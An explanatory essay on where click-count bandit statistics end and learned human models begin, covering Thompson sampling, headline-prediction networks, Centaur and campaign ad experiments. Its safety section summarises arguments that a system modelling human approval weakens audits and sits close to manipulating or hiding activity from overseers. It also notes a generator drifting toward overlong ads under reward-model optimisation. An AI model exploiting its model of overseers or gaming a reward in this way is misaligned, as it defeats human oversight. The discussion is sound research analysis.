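# Generalization to unseen people and situations as the line between response statistics and a human model

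## Background on bandits, reaction data and models of people

Advertisers, newspapers and political campaigns record how people react to their messages, and they use the record in two ways. Some keep a table of which message got more clicks and show that message more often. Others train a neural network on the record until it can predict how a stranger will react to a message nobody has seen yet. The table holds response statistics, which are stored counts or averages of how people reacted to particular stimuli. The network seems to hold something more, and people who work on AI safety would call it a human model, their broad term for any learned model of human preferences, approval, thought or behavior.

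The line between response statistics and a human model is not obvious. A natural proposal is that a human model, unlike a table of counts, generalizes to cases outside its data. This proposal needs to be much more precise, because engineers move from the table to a neural network in small steps, and almost every step involves some generalization.

### A bandit with two messages

The table is usually part of a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, records the reward and shifts toward the options with the highest rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual example of a gambler facing a machine with several levers, who can learn what each one pays only by pulling it. In its advertising version, the levers are banner ads and the payout is a click.

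Suppose a website has two messages, A and B. For each message, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the unknown click rate, the share of viewers who click. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean is α/(α+β), and it gets narrower as α+β grows. Both messages start at Beta(1,1), as in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012). This distribution is flat, so every click rate counts as equally likely. After each showing, the algorithm adds 1 to that message's α if the visitor clicked and 1 to its β if not. The other message's values stay the same.

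Suppose 200 visitors have now seen each message:

| Message | Clicks | No click | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 170 | Beta(31,171) | 0.153 |
| B | 20 | 180 | Beta(21,181) | 0.104 |

The means are slightly above the raw rates of 0.150 and 0.100 because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one click and one non-click to the data.

A greedy algorithm would show A to everybody from here on. Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, instead draws one random number from Beta(31,171) and one from Beta(21,181) for each new visitor, shows the message with the higher number, and updates that message's counts. The two curves overlap a little (their standard deviations are about 0.025 and 0.021), and A's number is higher roughly 93% of the time, so A gets about 93% of the next visitors. Given the data and the flat start, the probability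 that A has the higher click rate is also 93%. Russo and colleagues point out that these two probabilities are always equal.

If the next 200 visitors split in that proportion and click at about the old rates, A gets 28 clicks in 186 showings and B gets 1 click in 14. The distributions become Beta(59,329) and Beta(22,194), and A's share rises to about 97%. B gets less traffic as the evidence against it builds up, without anyone deciding that the test is over, and a lucky run for B would bring some of that traffic back.

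Showing a few visitors the option that seems worse can matter a lot when some options have far less data than others. In an example from the tutorial, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third, newer option twice in five. A greedy algorithm keeps choosing the first option and never learns whether the third is better. Thompson sampling gives the three options about 82%, 0% and 18% of the traffic, so it experiments where the results could still change which option looks best.

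After 600 visitors, the two-message bandit stores only four numbers. They don't record who clicked, at what time of day, or why, or what a visitor who saw A would have done with B. They don't record the wording of the messages either, so if an engineer replaced both messages with unrelated text, the stored distributions would not change until the clicks did.

When a third message, C, is added at Beta(1,1), the table predicts a click rate of 0.5 for it regardless of its text, more than three times the rate of the best message so far. Thompson sampling would at first send C about 85% of the traffic, because a draw from a flat curve usually beats draws near 0.15, and would reduce that share as non-clicks accumulate. An operator can start C at a more sensible value, but then the generalization comes from the operator rather than the table.

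Real tables look much like this one. The news site Upworthy ran randomized tests on its headlines between 2013 and 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports 17,681 headline tests in the archive, with 77,245 headlines, about 277 million showings and 3.7 million clicks. In one test, three headlines about gas drilling in New York each got around 2,700 showings. The plainest, about the state's water supply, got 15 clicks, a how-to version got 19, and a version featuring Yoko Ono got 34. A person reading these headlines immediately forms a theory about why the last one did best, which the click counts don't contain.

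### From counts to features to text

A contextual bandit also uses features of the person or the option when it chooses. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) built one called LinUCB and tested it on logged traffic from the Yahoo front page. To show why features help, they give the example of a male teenager, who is more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans.

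LinUCB represents each visitor as a short list of numbers, x. The raw description had over a thousand categories (gender, ten age bands, some two hundred places, a long record of past reading), which the team reduced to degrees of membership in five clusters of readers, plus a constant. The algorithm models an article's click rate as a weighted sum of those numbers, x·θ, with a separate set of weights θ for each article, fitted to past clicks on that article. It then adds a bonus to each prediction, which is large when it has little data on similar visitors for that article, and shows the article with the highest total. The bonus leads the algorithm to try articles whose click rates are uncertain, as random draws do in Thompson sampling.

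This version already generalizes to new people. A visitor with no recorded clicks on the current articles still falls near one of the clusters, so it uses the weights learned from other members of that cluster. It does not generalize to new articles, because their weights all start at zero.

Li and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid, in which the predicted click rate is z·β + x·θ. Here z describes the pairing of visitor and article in 36 numbers, and all articles share the weights β. In an invented example, the learned weights in β are a base rate of 0.05, an extra 0.06 when a young reader is shown a gadget story, and a deduction of 0.02 when an older reader is shown one. When an editor publishes a new gadget story, the algorithm predicts 0.11 for the young reader and 0.03 for the older one before it has any record of how people respond to that story.

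In the Yahoo data, the better version of LinUCB depended on how much data the algorithms learned from. With all the data, LinUCB with separate weights got 12.5% more clicks than a simple bandit without features, and the hybrid got 8.4% more. With 1% of the data, the gains were 12% for separate weights and about 20% for the hybrid. Sharing weights across articles helped when an article had too little data of its own to rely on. These figures come from replaying logged random traffic, not from a live trial. Li and colleagues prove that this replay method is unbiased under their assumptions.

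A regression with 36 shared weights can use what it learned from past clicks to predict clicks on unseen articles. Few people would say that it models readers in any rich sense, so anyone who treats such transfer as the line between response statistics and a human model has to explain this case.

Engineers still choose the features. Two gadget stories with the same tags get the same shared term, even if one headline is much more appealing than the other. The next step is to drop the tags and use a network that processes the headline's words. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) further trained an open language model with 8 billion parameters on Upworthy's clicks from before October 2014. They then tested it on 2,892 pairs of later headlines, each pair written for the same article. The model favored the headline that had won more clicks in 86.5%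 of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they only asked the same model which headline it would click, it was right on 53.7%.

The 86.5% somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since the test pairs were ones whose click rates clearly differed. The network identified the best headline in 46.1% of whole tests, which had a little over four candidates on average. In the same experiment, a logistic regression that learns one weight for each word and two-word phrase got 69.4% of the pairs right. A good part of the transfer to unseen headlines therefore does not require a model that processes whole sentences.

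This network also has no input about the reader, so it predicts the response of the average visitor to one website in one period. The network imagined at the start takes a message and a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old nurse who follows local news, and returns the probability that this person clicks on the message. The person and the message can then both be new at once.

In practice the table and the network often work together. Ye and colleagues convert a language model's predicted click rates into counts and add them to a bandit's table as if they were past data. A predicted rate of 1% can enter as 1 click in 100 showings, or as 10 in 1,000 if the operator trusts the model more. As real data arrives, it outweighs the prediction. In simulations on the Upworthy data, this method beat a plain bandit by 6 to 7% when traffic was scarce and by 2 to 3% when it was plentiful. Because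 the table mixes recorded clicks with model output, it is even harder to classify the whole system as either response statistics or a human model.

A network can also guide the writing of new messages, which the table cannot do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Meta collected past ads in which the advertiser had varied only the text, and trained a reward model to score the better-clicked text higher. A text generator then repeatedly wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the generator toward higher scores, with no human reader involved. This procedure works only because the reward model can score text that no one has seen. Meta had to add a penalty on length because the generator drifted toward ads that were too long. Over ten weeks, with about 35,000 advertisers,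 those who had the resulting tool got 6.7% more clicks per showing than those who had a version that only imitated good ads. The p-value was about 0.03, and Meta was measuring its own product.

### Why anyone wants a line

The need to distinguish response statistics from a human model comes from AI safety rather than engineering. In particular, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) advise caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* about designs for artificial general intelligence that rely on human models. Most safety proposals have a system learn what people want from their choices, statements or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more work on approaches that don't use human models.

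They separate people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time. Human models capture these procedures. Their example is a highly accurate predictor of human yes/no approval over descriptions of outcomes. The definition is very broad. Meta's reward model clearly fits it, since it learned from observed behavior which texts people favor. Taken literally, the definition might even include the bandit's four numbers, as a tiny estimate of what people choose, and a warning that covers those numbers is too broad to be of much use.

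Their longest argument concerns independent audits. Imagine a system that designs the transit network for a new city. Engineers test it on made-up cities and find its designs sensible. Suppose one design in ten is good, and a good design looks good to the engineers 90% of the time. If the system contains no information about the engineers, a bad design might look good to them 10% of the time, so a design that looks good has a 50% chance of being good. If the system contains an accurate model of what engineers approve of and has shaped its designs to suit, a bad design might look good to them 80% of the time, and the chance falls to about 11%. The engineers check equally carefully in both cases, but their approval is weaker evidence in the second because the system has already used a model of it to shape the designs.

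The problem remains even without a human model. If engineers reject a strange design, debug the system and run it again, the whole process favors outputs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization and consider it weaker than the in-loop kind, where the system itself optimizes against a model of the judge. Meta's generator is a fairly good example of in-loop optimization because every draft gets a score, whereas a team of engineers rejects only a handful of versions. A bandit fits neither description well. It optimizes directly against people's reactions, but each trial requires showing something to a real visitor, and it has no model of the visitor to test options on between showings.

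They also worry about manipulation, because a system with "a good psychological model of humans" can infer what mistakes people will make and what they will overlook, which makes it easier to hide activity from overseers or persuade them. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people might produce one that manipulates them. Further down their list are the risks that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a model of goal-directed people might contain goal-directed parts of its own, though they rate the added risk from the latter as small.

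Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that these arguments are decisive. They admit that it is hard to get useful work from a system that contains nothing about people, and that even puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. Still, they conclude that the choice should be a configuration bit, set early, so that a system models humans either very well or not at all. An engineer who chooses the second option has to know what counts as not modeling humans.

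### Shah's objections and the spectrum

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with most of this, first in written comments and later in a long conversation with Scott Garrabrant. He accepted the point about manipulation. On audits, he agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was far smaller than the effect of getting the alignment scheme right. He also argued that because an audit checks whether a system acts in line with human preferences, a system that passes must already contain some information about those preferences. If that is unavoidable, then having no human model at all was never possible.

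He was just as unmoved by the scenario in which someone makes an error when writing human values into an optimizer and no one can later correct it, because he did not expect anyone to build systems that way. Above all, he doubted that a general scientific reasoner could be made without human data. He would bet against it because learning to reason from people is so much easier than rediscovering reasoning from scratch, though he allowed that narrow successes such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, show that it can sometimes be done.

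Shah's most useful suggestion here is to treat human modeling as an amount, on a scale from 0 to 10, rather than look for a line that may not exist. He argued that the task mostly determines the amount. Designing better transistors needs little human modeling, even if a human gives the feedback, while sales and marketing need a great deal. Garrabrant persuaded him that more information about people gets in if they give feedback on how a system reasons as well as on its results. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that this might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add perhaps 1% to a marketing system, which already has a lot of it.

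Garrabrant had come to base his argument on oversight. He thinks it is very hard to tell harmless reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning about people by looking inside a system. Telling reasoning about physics from reasoning about people seems more feasible to him, perhaps with twenty years of work. This is an argument for drawing the line to exclude all human modeling, even if some of it is harmless, because overseers could enforce that line.

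The scale is better than a binary distinction, but the task alone cannot explain how far the systems considered here model people. The two-message bandit and Meta's reward model both aim to get more clicks, which puts them at the marketing end of the scale, yet the bandit contains only four numbers while the reward model can score any sentence. Shah had very capable systems in mind, which are likely to learn whatever the task rewards them for learning. For less capable systems, the task determines how much a model of people would help, and the design and data determine how much of one the system can hold.

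Mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another, does not separate response statistics from human models either. Garrabrant spoke of checking for it between a system and people. Another participant objected that this sets the bar too low, and Garrabrant agreed that it should not be the test. The four numbers in the click table contain some information about people, so by this measure the table would already count as a human model.

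### Behavior, minds and three proposed marks

The debate is also ambiguous about what kind of model is at issue. The audit argument requires only an accurate predictor of yes and no. The manipulation argument involves a psychological model, and the worry about models that suffer makes sense only if the model reproduces something of what goes on inside a person. A system could predict yes and no accurately without meeting either of the other two conditions.

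A model of behavior is a system that predicts what people do, regardless of what it represents internally. A model of minds is a model of behavior that predicts using variables that stand for mental states such as beliefs, desires or attention. These variables need not be correct or deliberately built in, and the system need not have a mind of its own. Every model of minds is a model of behavior by definition, but it is an open question whether a model of behavior is also a model of minds.

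A headline promises a celebrity's secret but withholds the celebrity's name. Two networks each predict a click rate of 3%, one from a learned association between such wording and clicks, the other from an internal variable that tracks whether the reader already knows the name. For a reader who came across the name a minute ago, the first still predicts 3%, while the second predicts, say, 0.5%. This drop isn't enough to show that a network represents what the reader knows. A third network could also predict 0.5% because it has learned from browsing logs that people who have opened a certain page rarely click this headline. Whether its feature for "opened that page" represents knowledge depends on what else changes the feature. It is a browsing statistic if only that page changes it, but calling it a variable for what the reader knows begins to seem fair if it responds in the same way when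 the reader heard the name on the radio or from a friend.

Sounding like a person is a poor guide to how well a language model predicts behavior here. In the headline experiment, the language model that Jung and An simply asked for its choice leaned toward headlines phrased as questions. People say they prefer such headlines, but questions lowered clicks, and the model predicted what readers did barely better than chance.

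Three proposed signs that response statistics have become a human model are transfer, compositional structure and counterfactual accuracy. Transfer means the system is accurate about people, stimuli or situations absent from its training data, and these three kinds of novelty can occur separately. Compositional structure means the system represents people and messages with reusable parts, which it can recombine to cover new cases. Counterfactual accuracy means it correctly predicts what the same person would have done if something had been different.

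The bandit's table fails the first two outright but does a little better on counterfactuals. Which message a visitor sees is partly random, so the gap between 0.153 and 0.104 estimates how the click rate would change if the site switched everybody from B to A. This answers a what-if question about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value, and it requires no facts about any visitor. But the estimate applies only to visitors as a group. The table has nothing more specific than the group's average for a woman who saw B this morning and did not click.

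## Predicting new people, new messages and new situations

Some kinds of transfer are much easier than others. A website can get new visitors, publish new headlines, attract an entirely different audience, or be read in different circumstances. The bandit's table works very well for one of these changes, so the claim that a system "generalizes" means little unless we specify what it generalizes to.

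### The grid of people and messages

Engineers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, sort predictions into four cases by whether the training data includes only the person, only the item, both or neither. Research on pairwise learning uses the same four cases for predictions about pairs of any kind. Engineers call a person or item with no history a "cold start".

To see what each cell requires, write one person's response to one message as a sum:

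response = μ + p + m + g + noise

Here μ is the average click rate over all people and messages. The person effect p is how much more this person clicks than others, whatever the message. The message effect m is how much better this message does than others, averaged over people. The person-by-message effect g is how much more or less this person clicks on this message than expected from p and m. Noise covers everything else, such as a phone ringing at the wrong moment.

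Suppose the average click rate is 10%. Nora, a nurse, clicks 4 points more than most people, and a headline about hospital staffing does 3 points better than most headlines. Nora likes it by a further 5 points because it concerns her job, so her true chance of clicking is 22%. A system that identifies people and messages only by their names can predict the following:

| Case | Terms the data supply | Prediction for Nora | Typical error |
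|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen, but never together | μ, p, m | 17% | 5.0 points |
| New person, seen message | μ, m | 13% | 6.4 points |
| Seen person, new message | μ, p | 14% | 5.8 points |
| Both new | μ | 10% | 7.1 points |

The last column assumes that p, m and g vary independently, with standard deviations of 4, 3 and 5 points, and that the system has enough data to estimate every previously seen term accurately. Each missing term adds its variance to the squared error. When both the person and the message are new, the typical error is √(16 + 9 + 25), or about 7.1 points.

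A system can fill in missing terms only if it has descriptions of the new person or message. Age and occupation might predict part of p for a stranger, and a headline's wording might predict part of m. Predicting g when both are new requires a description of each and a way to combine them. The hybrid version of LinUCB did this crudely, with one shared weight for the pairing of young readers with gadget stories.

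Choosing a message needs fewer terms than predicting a click. Nora's general readiness to click, p, raises her response to every message equally, so it drops out when a site compares two messages for her. Only m and g matter. The bandit's table estimates m for the messages it has tried and leaves out g. It doesn't distinguish one visitor from another, but its averages remain correct as long as new visitors come from the same population as the old ones. In the earlier example, it predicts about 153 clicks on message A from the next 1,000 new visitors, give or take 28.

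An opinion poll generalizes to millions of people in the same way. Accuracy on unseen people therefore can't be the line between response statistics and a human model, because then every sample average would be a human model. A stricter test would require predictions that differ correctly from one unseen person to the next. The table fails that test because it has the same number for everyone for a given message.

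### When the audience changes

All this depends on new visitors coming from the same population. Suppose young and old readers respond differently to the two messages:

| Message | Young | Old | Audience 75% young | Audience 25% young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 16% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.5% |

With 75% young visitors, A's click rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%, and A easily beats B. With 25% young visitors, A's rate falls to 8%, and B wins. B overtakes A when the share of young visitors drops below about 44%, even though each age group clicks at the same rates as before.

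With equal numbers of young and old, A would get 12% and B 11%, so the message effects are only half a point above and below the mean. The person-by-message effects are 4.5 points in each direction. The 5.5-point lead with a young audience is therefore mostly g, averaged over whoever happened to visit, but the table records it as if it were a property of the message.

The table will eventually correct itself, but slowly. Say it has recorded 9,000 showings of A at 16% and 1,000 of B at 10.5% when the audience flips. A's stored average would need almost 20,000 more showings at 8% before it fell to 10.5%. The few visitors who still see B would speed this up a little. For this reason, engineers often give old data less weight, which makes the estimates noisier.

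A better repair is to keep separate counts for young and old visitors and weight them by each group's share of the new audience. This gives the right answer immediately and requires storing only eight numbers instead of four. Those numbers are still just counts, so handling a shift in a recorded characteristic can't distinguish a human model from response statistics either.

The approach needs too much data when there are many characteristics. Two genders, ten age bands and two hundred places make 4,000 groups, so showing a message 200 times to each group would take 800,000 showings. The median Upworthy headline or image variant got about 3,100 in the archive that Ye and colleagues used. A system with that little data has to assume that similar groups respond similarly, so it is no longer only counting responses. Weighting also assumes that young people in the new audience react like young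 people in the old one, and there are causal rules for when a result can be transferred between populations in this way.

### Why more participants don't help with new messages

Researchers who test many people on a few messages can mistake evidence about those messages for evidence about messages in general. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether questions make better headlines than statements. She writes one of each, shows each to 10,000 people, and finds that the question's click rate is 1.5 percentage points higher. With click rates near 10%, the standard error from chance variation among readers is about 0.4 points, so the result looks conclusive.

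But headlines of the same type also differ from one another. If their true click rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, one question and one statement will typically differ by about 4.2 points even if the question mark has no effect. Adding readers wouldn't reduce that figure, but spreading the same 20,000 readers over twenty questions and twenty statements would reduce the standard error for the comparison between types to about 1 point.

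The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, in experiments that used particular words to support claims about language. A researcher who analyzes her headlines as a fixed set can generalize to new readers but only to those same headlines. To generalize to other headlines, she has to treat hers as a random factor, meaning a sample from the larger set she cares about. Judd, Westfall and Kenny found the problem throughout social psychology. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they give the example of experiments on implicit attitudes, in which researchers show participants photographs of particular Black and white people but seldom account for the sampling of those photographs. The same three psychologists point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017) that traditional methods assume only one random factor, normally the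 participants.

Tests of neural networks can go wrong in the same way. If an engineer holds out a random fifth of all showings, nearly every held-out headline will also appear in the training data, and a network can do well by memorizing each headline's click rate. That test covers only new people, and the bandit's table would pass it too. Ye and colleagues kept all the headlines from each Upworthy test together when they split the data. Because Upworthy's editors sometimes reran a headline, they also deleted held-out tests that repeated a headline from training. This left 3,263 held-out tests, about 270 fewer than a fifth of the archive.

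### Transfer error, measured on lotteries

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) define a measure for larger changes, called transfer error. They divide data into domains, such as groups of people from different experiments. A model's transfer error is its average error on one domain after being fit to one or more others.

Some groups are harder to predict than others, so this error is also divided by the lowest error that any compared method achieves when fitted directly to the new group's data. A normalized error of 2 means the transfer error is twice that lowest error. Transfer deterioration is a model's transfer error divided by its own error after refitting to the new group, so it indicates how much new data would help. A model that is equally bad everywhere has little deterioration but a large transfer error, so the two measures can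 rank models differently.

Andrews and colleagues use these measures to compare two economic theories with two general-purpose learning methods on data from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. The participants considered lotteries with two possible prizes and stated the certain payment they would value as much as each lottery. One of the theories, cumulative prospect theory, turns each prize into a subjective value and each probability into a decision weight. A gain of z dollars has the value z^α, a loss has the value −(−z)^β, and a probability p gets the weight δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ). With α = 0.9, δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, for instance, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4.8%. The theory predicts that people would value a 1% chance of $100 at about $3.45, although that lottery pays $1 on average.

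A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can learn almost any pattern in the data without such a formula. When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested within the same group, the forest did slightly better than the economic theories. Cumulative prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the forest's, and the forest beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups.

The order reversed when they fitted the models to one group and tested them on another. The middle 90% of normalized errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. The forest often transferred well, but its worst errors were much larger than prospect theory's.

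The cause seems to be new lotteries rather than new people. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in thirty countries, which used the same 27 lotteries almost everywhere. Among those groups, the ranges of transfer error were practically the same for all the methods. Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A one-parameter theory of risk aversion and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly. A new lottery then pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The theory predicts a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the lottery's worst outcome.

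The forest did especially badly when all its training lotteries had the same two prizes. Its estimated error in those 129 transfers, based on a simple rule fitted to the results, was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times in the rest. The gap also shrank when the researchers trained on three groups instead of one. A flexible method may therefore transfer well if its training data cover enough kinds of lottery. A random forest is also much smaller than Centaur, a large language model trained further on data from many psychology experiments.

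Prospect theory has four fitted numbers here, as many as the two-message bandit. The bandit's numbers apply only to the two messages it has shown, while the theory's apply to any lottery with two prizes, including lotteries nobody has ever offered. The amount of stored information doesn't determine how far a system can transfer. In this case, the ability to transfer comes mostly from the theory's formula, which economists supplied before seeing these data.

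### What a prediction for a new headline is worth

No comparable formula exists for headlines, so a system has to learn from past clicks what makes a new headline appealing. Like Jung and An, Ye and colleagues trained a language model on Upworthy's clicks, and it picked the best headline in 46.9% of the held-out tests. They give the accuracy of random guessing as 33%, although the number of headlines per test in the archive suggests it is closer to 25%.

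Either way, the model does better than people. In a survey with 4,571 responses, human judges did no better than chance at choosing between two headlines whose click rates clearly differed. GPT-4, prompted to choose without training on Upworthy's clicks, got at most 40% of the tests right.

Linear regression did nearly as well as the fully trained network, at 46.3%. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate language model produces from a text, and learned one weight for each number. The embedding model had already learned a great deal about language, but the system learned how readers react only through these weights. Raising the training share from 20% to 70% of the archive improved accuracy only from 44% to 46%. Much of what decides a headline's success seems to be information that these models can't extract from its text.

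The value of such predictions is clearest when they are compared with actual clicks. LOLA, in which Ye and colleagues add predictions to a bandit's counts, makes two optimistic estimates of each headline's click rate. One uses only real clicks, and the other also includes the prediction, given the weight of 1,000 showings. LOLA then shows the headline whose lower estimate is highest.

LOLA makes two estimates of a headline's click rate, one from real clicks alone and one that also includes the model's prediction, and uses the lower. This limits the damage when the model overrates a bad headline. Suppose the model predicts 2% for a headline whose true rate is 1%, and the site shows three headlines equally often. After 50 showings and one click, the estimate from real clicks is a very loose 4.5% and the one that includes the prediction is 2.6%, so LOLA uses the estimate with the prediction.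 After 400 showings and four clicks, the two are 2.1% and 2.3%, so LOLA uses the estimate from real clicks alone.

Ye and colleagues also compared a plain bandit with a site that relied on the model alone and never learned from new clicks. The bandit got 6.4% fewer clicks with 50 showings per headline and 2.7% more with 1,000. The two were about equal somewhere between 400 and 600 showings, so on this website, the model's prediction for an unseen headline was as useful as roughly 500 readers' reactions to it. That helps with news, which goes stale in a day or two, but it is a modest amount of evidence.

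The comparison simulated clicks using each headline's average in the archive, so every simulated reader came from the same audience in the same circumstances as the original test. The random split also drew training and test headlines from the same period, 2013 to 2015. Ye and colleagues found little sign that readers' tastes changed over those years, but they warn that their results may not describe readers today.

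### Campaign ads from one election to the next

Elections are a much harder test, because the candidates, the issues and the competing messages all change. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive of 146 experiments on 617 video ads, which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. About half a million participants each watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, chosen at random. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, how favorably they saw the candidate, or both. The researchers had access to every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not hide unfavorable results.

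The average ad raised support on the voting question by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. After removing sampling noise, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that true effects had standard deviations of about 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively, so an ad 50% more persuasive than the average is quite common. The article's text gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.

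To find out whether anyone could have predicted the better ads, research assistants coded features that scholars and campaign staff consider important, including the tone, the speaker, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, the use of facts and how "pushy" the ad was. The researchers then checked whether the same features were associated with larger effects in different contests. Only one of the 39 comparisons was consistent. Pushier ads had larger effects on how favorably people saw the candidate in both 2020 contests, but not on the voting question.

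The count of one consistent feature in 39 probably understates how well prediction can work. Hewitt and colleagues count a feature as consistent only if it is statistically significant, with the same sign, in every contest. If a feature had the same real effect everywhere and each test had a 50% chance of detecting it, it would be significant in three contests out of three only one time in eight. The coding was also rough. Two raters often disagreed about pushiness, for example, and a network that processes the whole video might find patterns these labels miss.

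Still, the features didn't explain effects very well even within a single contest. After correction, the main features together explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on the voting question, and none in the presidential race. The 39% came from the 2020 races below the presidency, where the evidence that the ads differed at all was weakest (p = 0.054).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this instability. An ad about a candidate's experience may work well just after an opponent has attacked that experience, and do little otherwise. In the sum above, this means that the message effect m depends on the situation. Data from a single election, even with a million respondents, therefore reveal little about how m varies between elections. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* makes a similar claim about topics, arguing that an issue's average result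 in the company's 2025 tests mostly reflects the quality of the ads that campaigns happened to test, and that the best ads persuade on any topic. Swayable sells these tests, so it has an interest in concluding that campaigns need them.

Measurements of a particular ad seem to stay accurate longer than rules about what makes ads work. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed studies that tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. They also cite an earlier study in which seven ads had similar effects at several points in one election cycle. So a table of past results can remain useful for the same ads within a campaign, even if nobody knows which features made the best ones succeed.

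In simulations based on these estimates, campaigns did best when they spent more than 10% of their media budget on testing ads. A campaign with $5 million gained about 15,000 votes this way, on top of the 25,000 it would have won from advertising without tests. These figures assume that differences between ads in a survey shrink in proportion when the same ads run on television. Hewitt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption.

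## How well current networks predict unseen people and unseen experiments

Researchers trained and tested the headline networks on headlines from the same website. To test transfer to new situations, they need data on many kinds of situation, so that they can leave whole kinds out of training. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe such a dataset, Psych-101, which covers 160 psychology experiments, and Centaur, the language model they trained on it.

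### Centaur's four tests

The Psych-101 dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Some chose between slot machines, while others took memory tests, learned to sort objects into categories or planned several moves ahead. Researchers wrote out each session as plain text, with the instructions, every stimulus, the key the person pressed and any feedback. To build Centaur, they froze Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained added parameters equal to 0.15% of that number. The training score counted only the words that recorded a person's response, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the text around them.

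Binz and colleagues measure accuracy by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave higher probability to what people did. If the model gave probability p to the choice a person made, the error for that choice is −ln p, in units called nats. The error is 0.22 for p = 0.8, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 2.30 for p = 0.1, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Reversing the formula converts an average error into a typical probability. A model with an average error of 0.44 typically gave about 64% probability to the choice people made, since e^−0.44 is 0.64.

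| Test | What is new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | People | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | People and cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three-armed bandit | People and number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | People and domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialist models are those cognitive scientists designed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for choices between gambles. Errors can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tasks differ in how many options people had and how erratically they chose.

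Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%, so the test covered new people but no new experiments. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. It predicted choices better than the specialist model in all but one experiment.

Before each prediction about one of these new people, the model receives the session so far, including that person's earlier choices, so by the fiftieth trial it has 49 of them. The test therefore starts in the grid's cell for new people and moves toward the cell for known people as the session goes on. It also slightly disadvantages the specialist models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each person separately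 and then predict that person's remaining choices.

The new cover story is a small step beyond this. Psych-101 includes the usual version of the two-step task, in which people choose a spaceship that takes them to one planet or another, then choose again there in search of treasure. The held-out experiment has the same structure but uses magic carpets, so Centaur only needed to treat a carpet as it had treated a spaceship. A table indexed by the words of the stimuli would still fail on this experiment.

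The three-armed bandit changes the task itself. Psych-101 includes bandit experiments with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the new task falls between familiar ones. The specialist model's error was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 it would get by guessing evenly among the three options. Centaur's large lead over it is therefore partly due to a weak baseline, and the gap between Centaur and Llama is more informative.

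Logical reasoning is the largest departure from the training data. Binz and colleagues kept all studies of it out of Psych-101, although they included studies of probabilistic and causal reasoning. The test items were based on the entrance exam for American law schools, and Centaur's error was 0.27 lower than Llama's. But questions in that exam have five answers, and guessing evenly among them would give an error of 1.61. If the experiment kept that format throughout, Centaur did no better than even guessing by this measure. Its training would then have transferred only modestly, mainly by correcting Llama's tendency to give too little probability to the answers people chose.

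Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted behavior well in six further experiments outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur was not trained on response times, but its uncertainty about each choice could be used to predict them, since people tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain. Regressions based on this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialist models.

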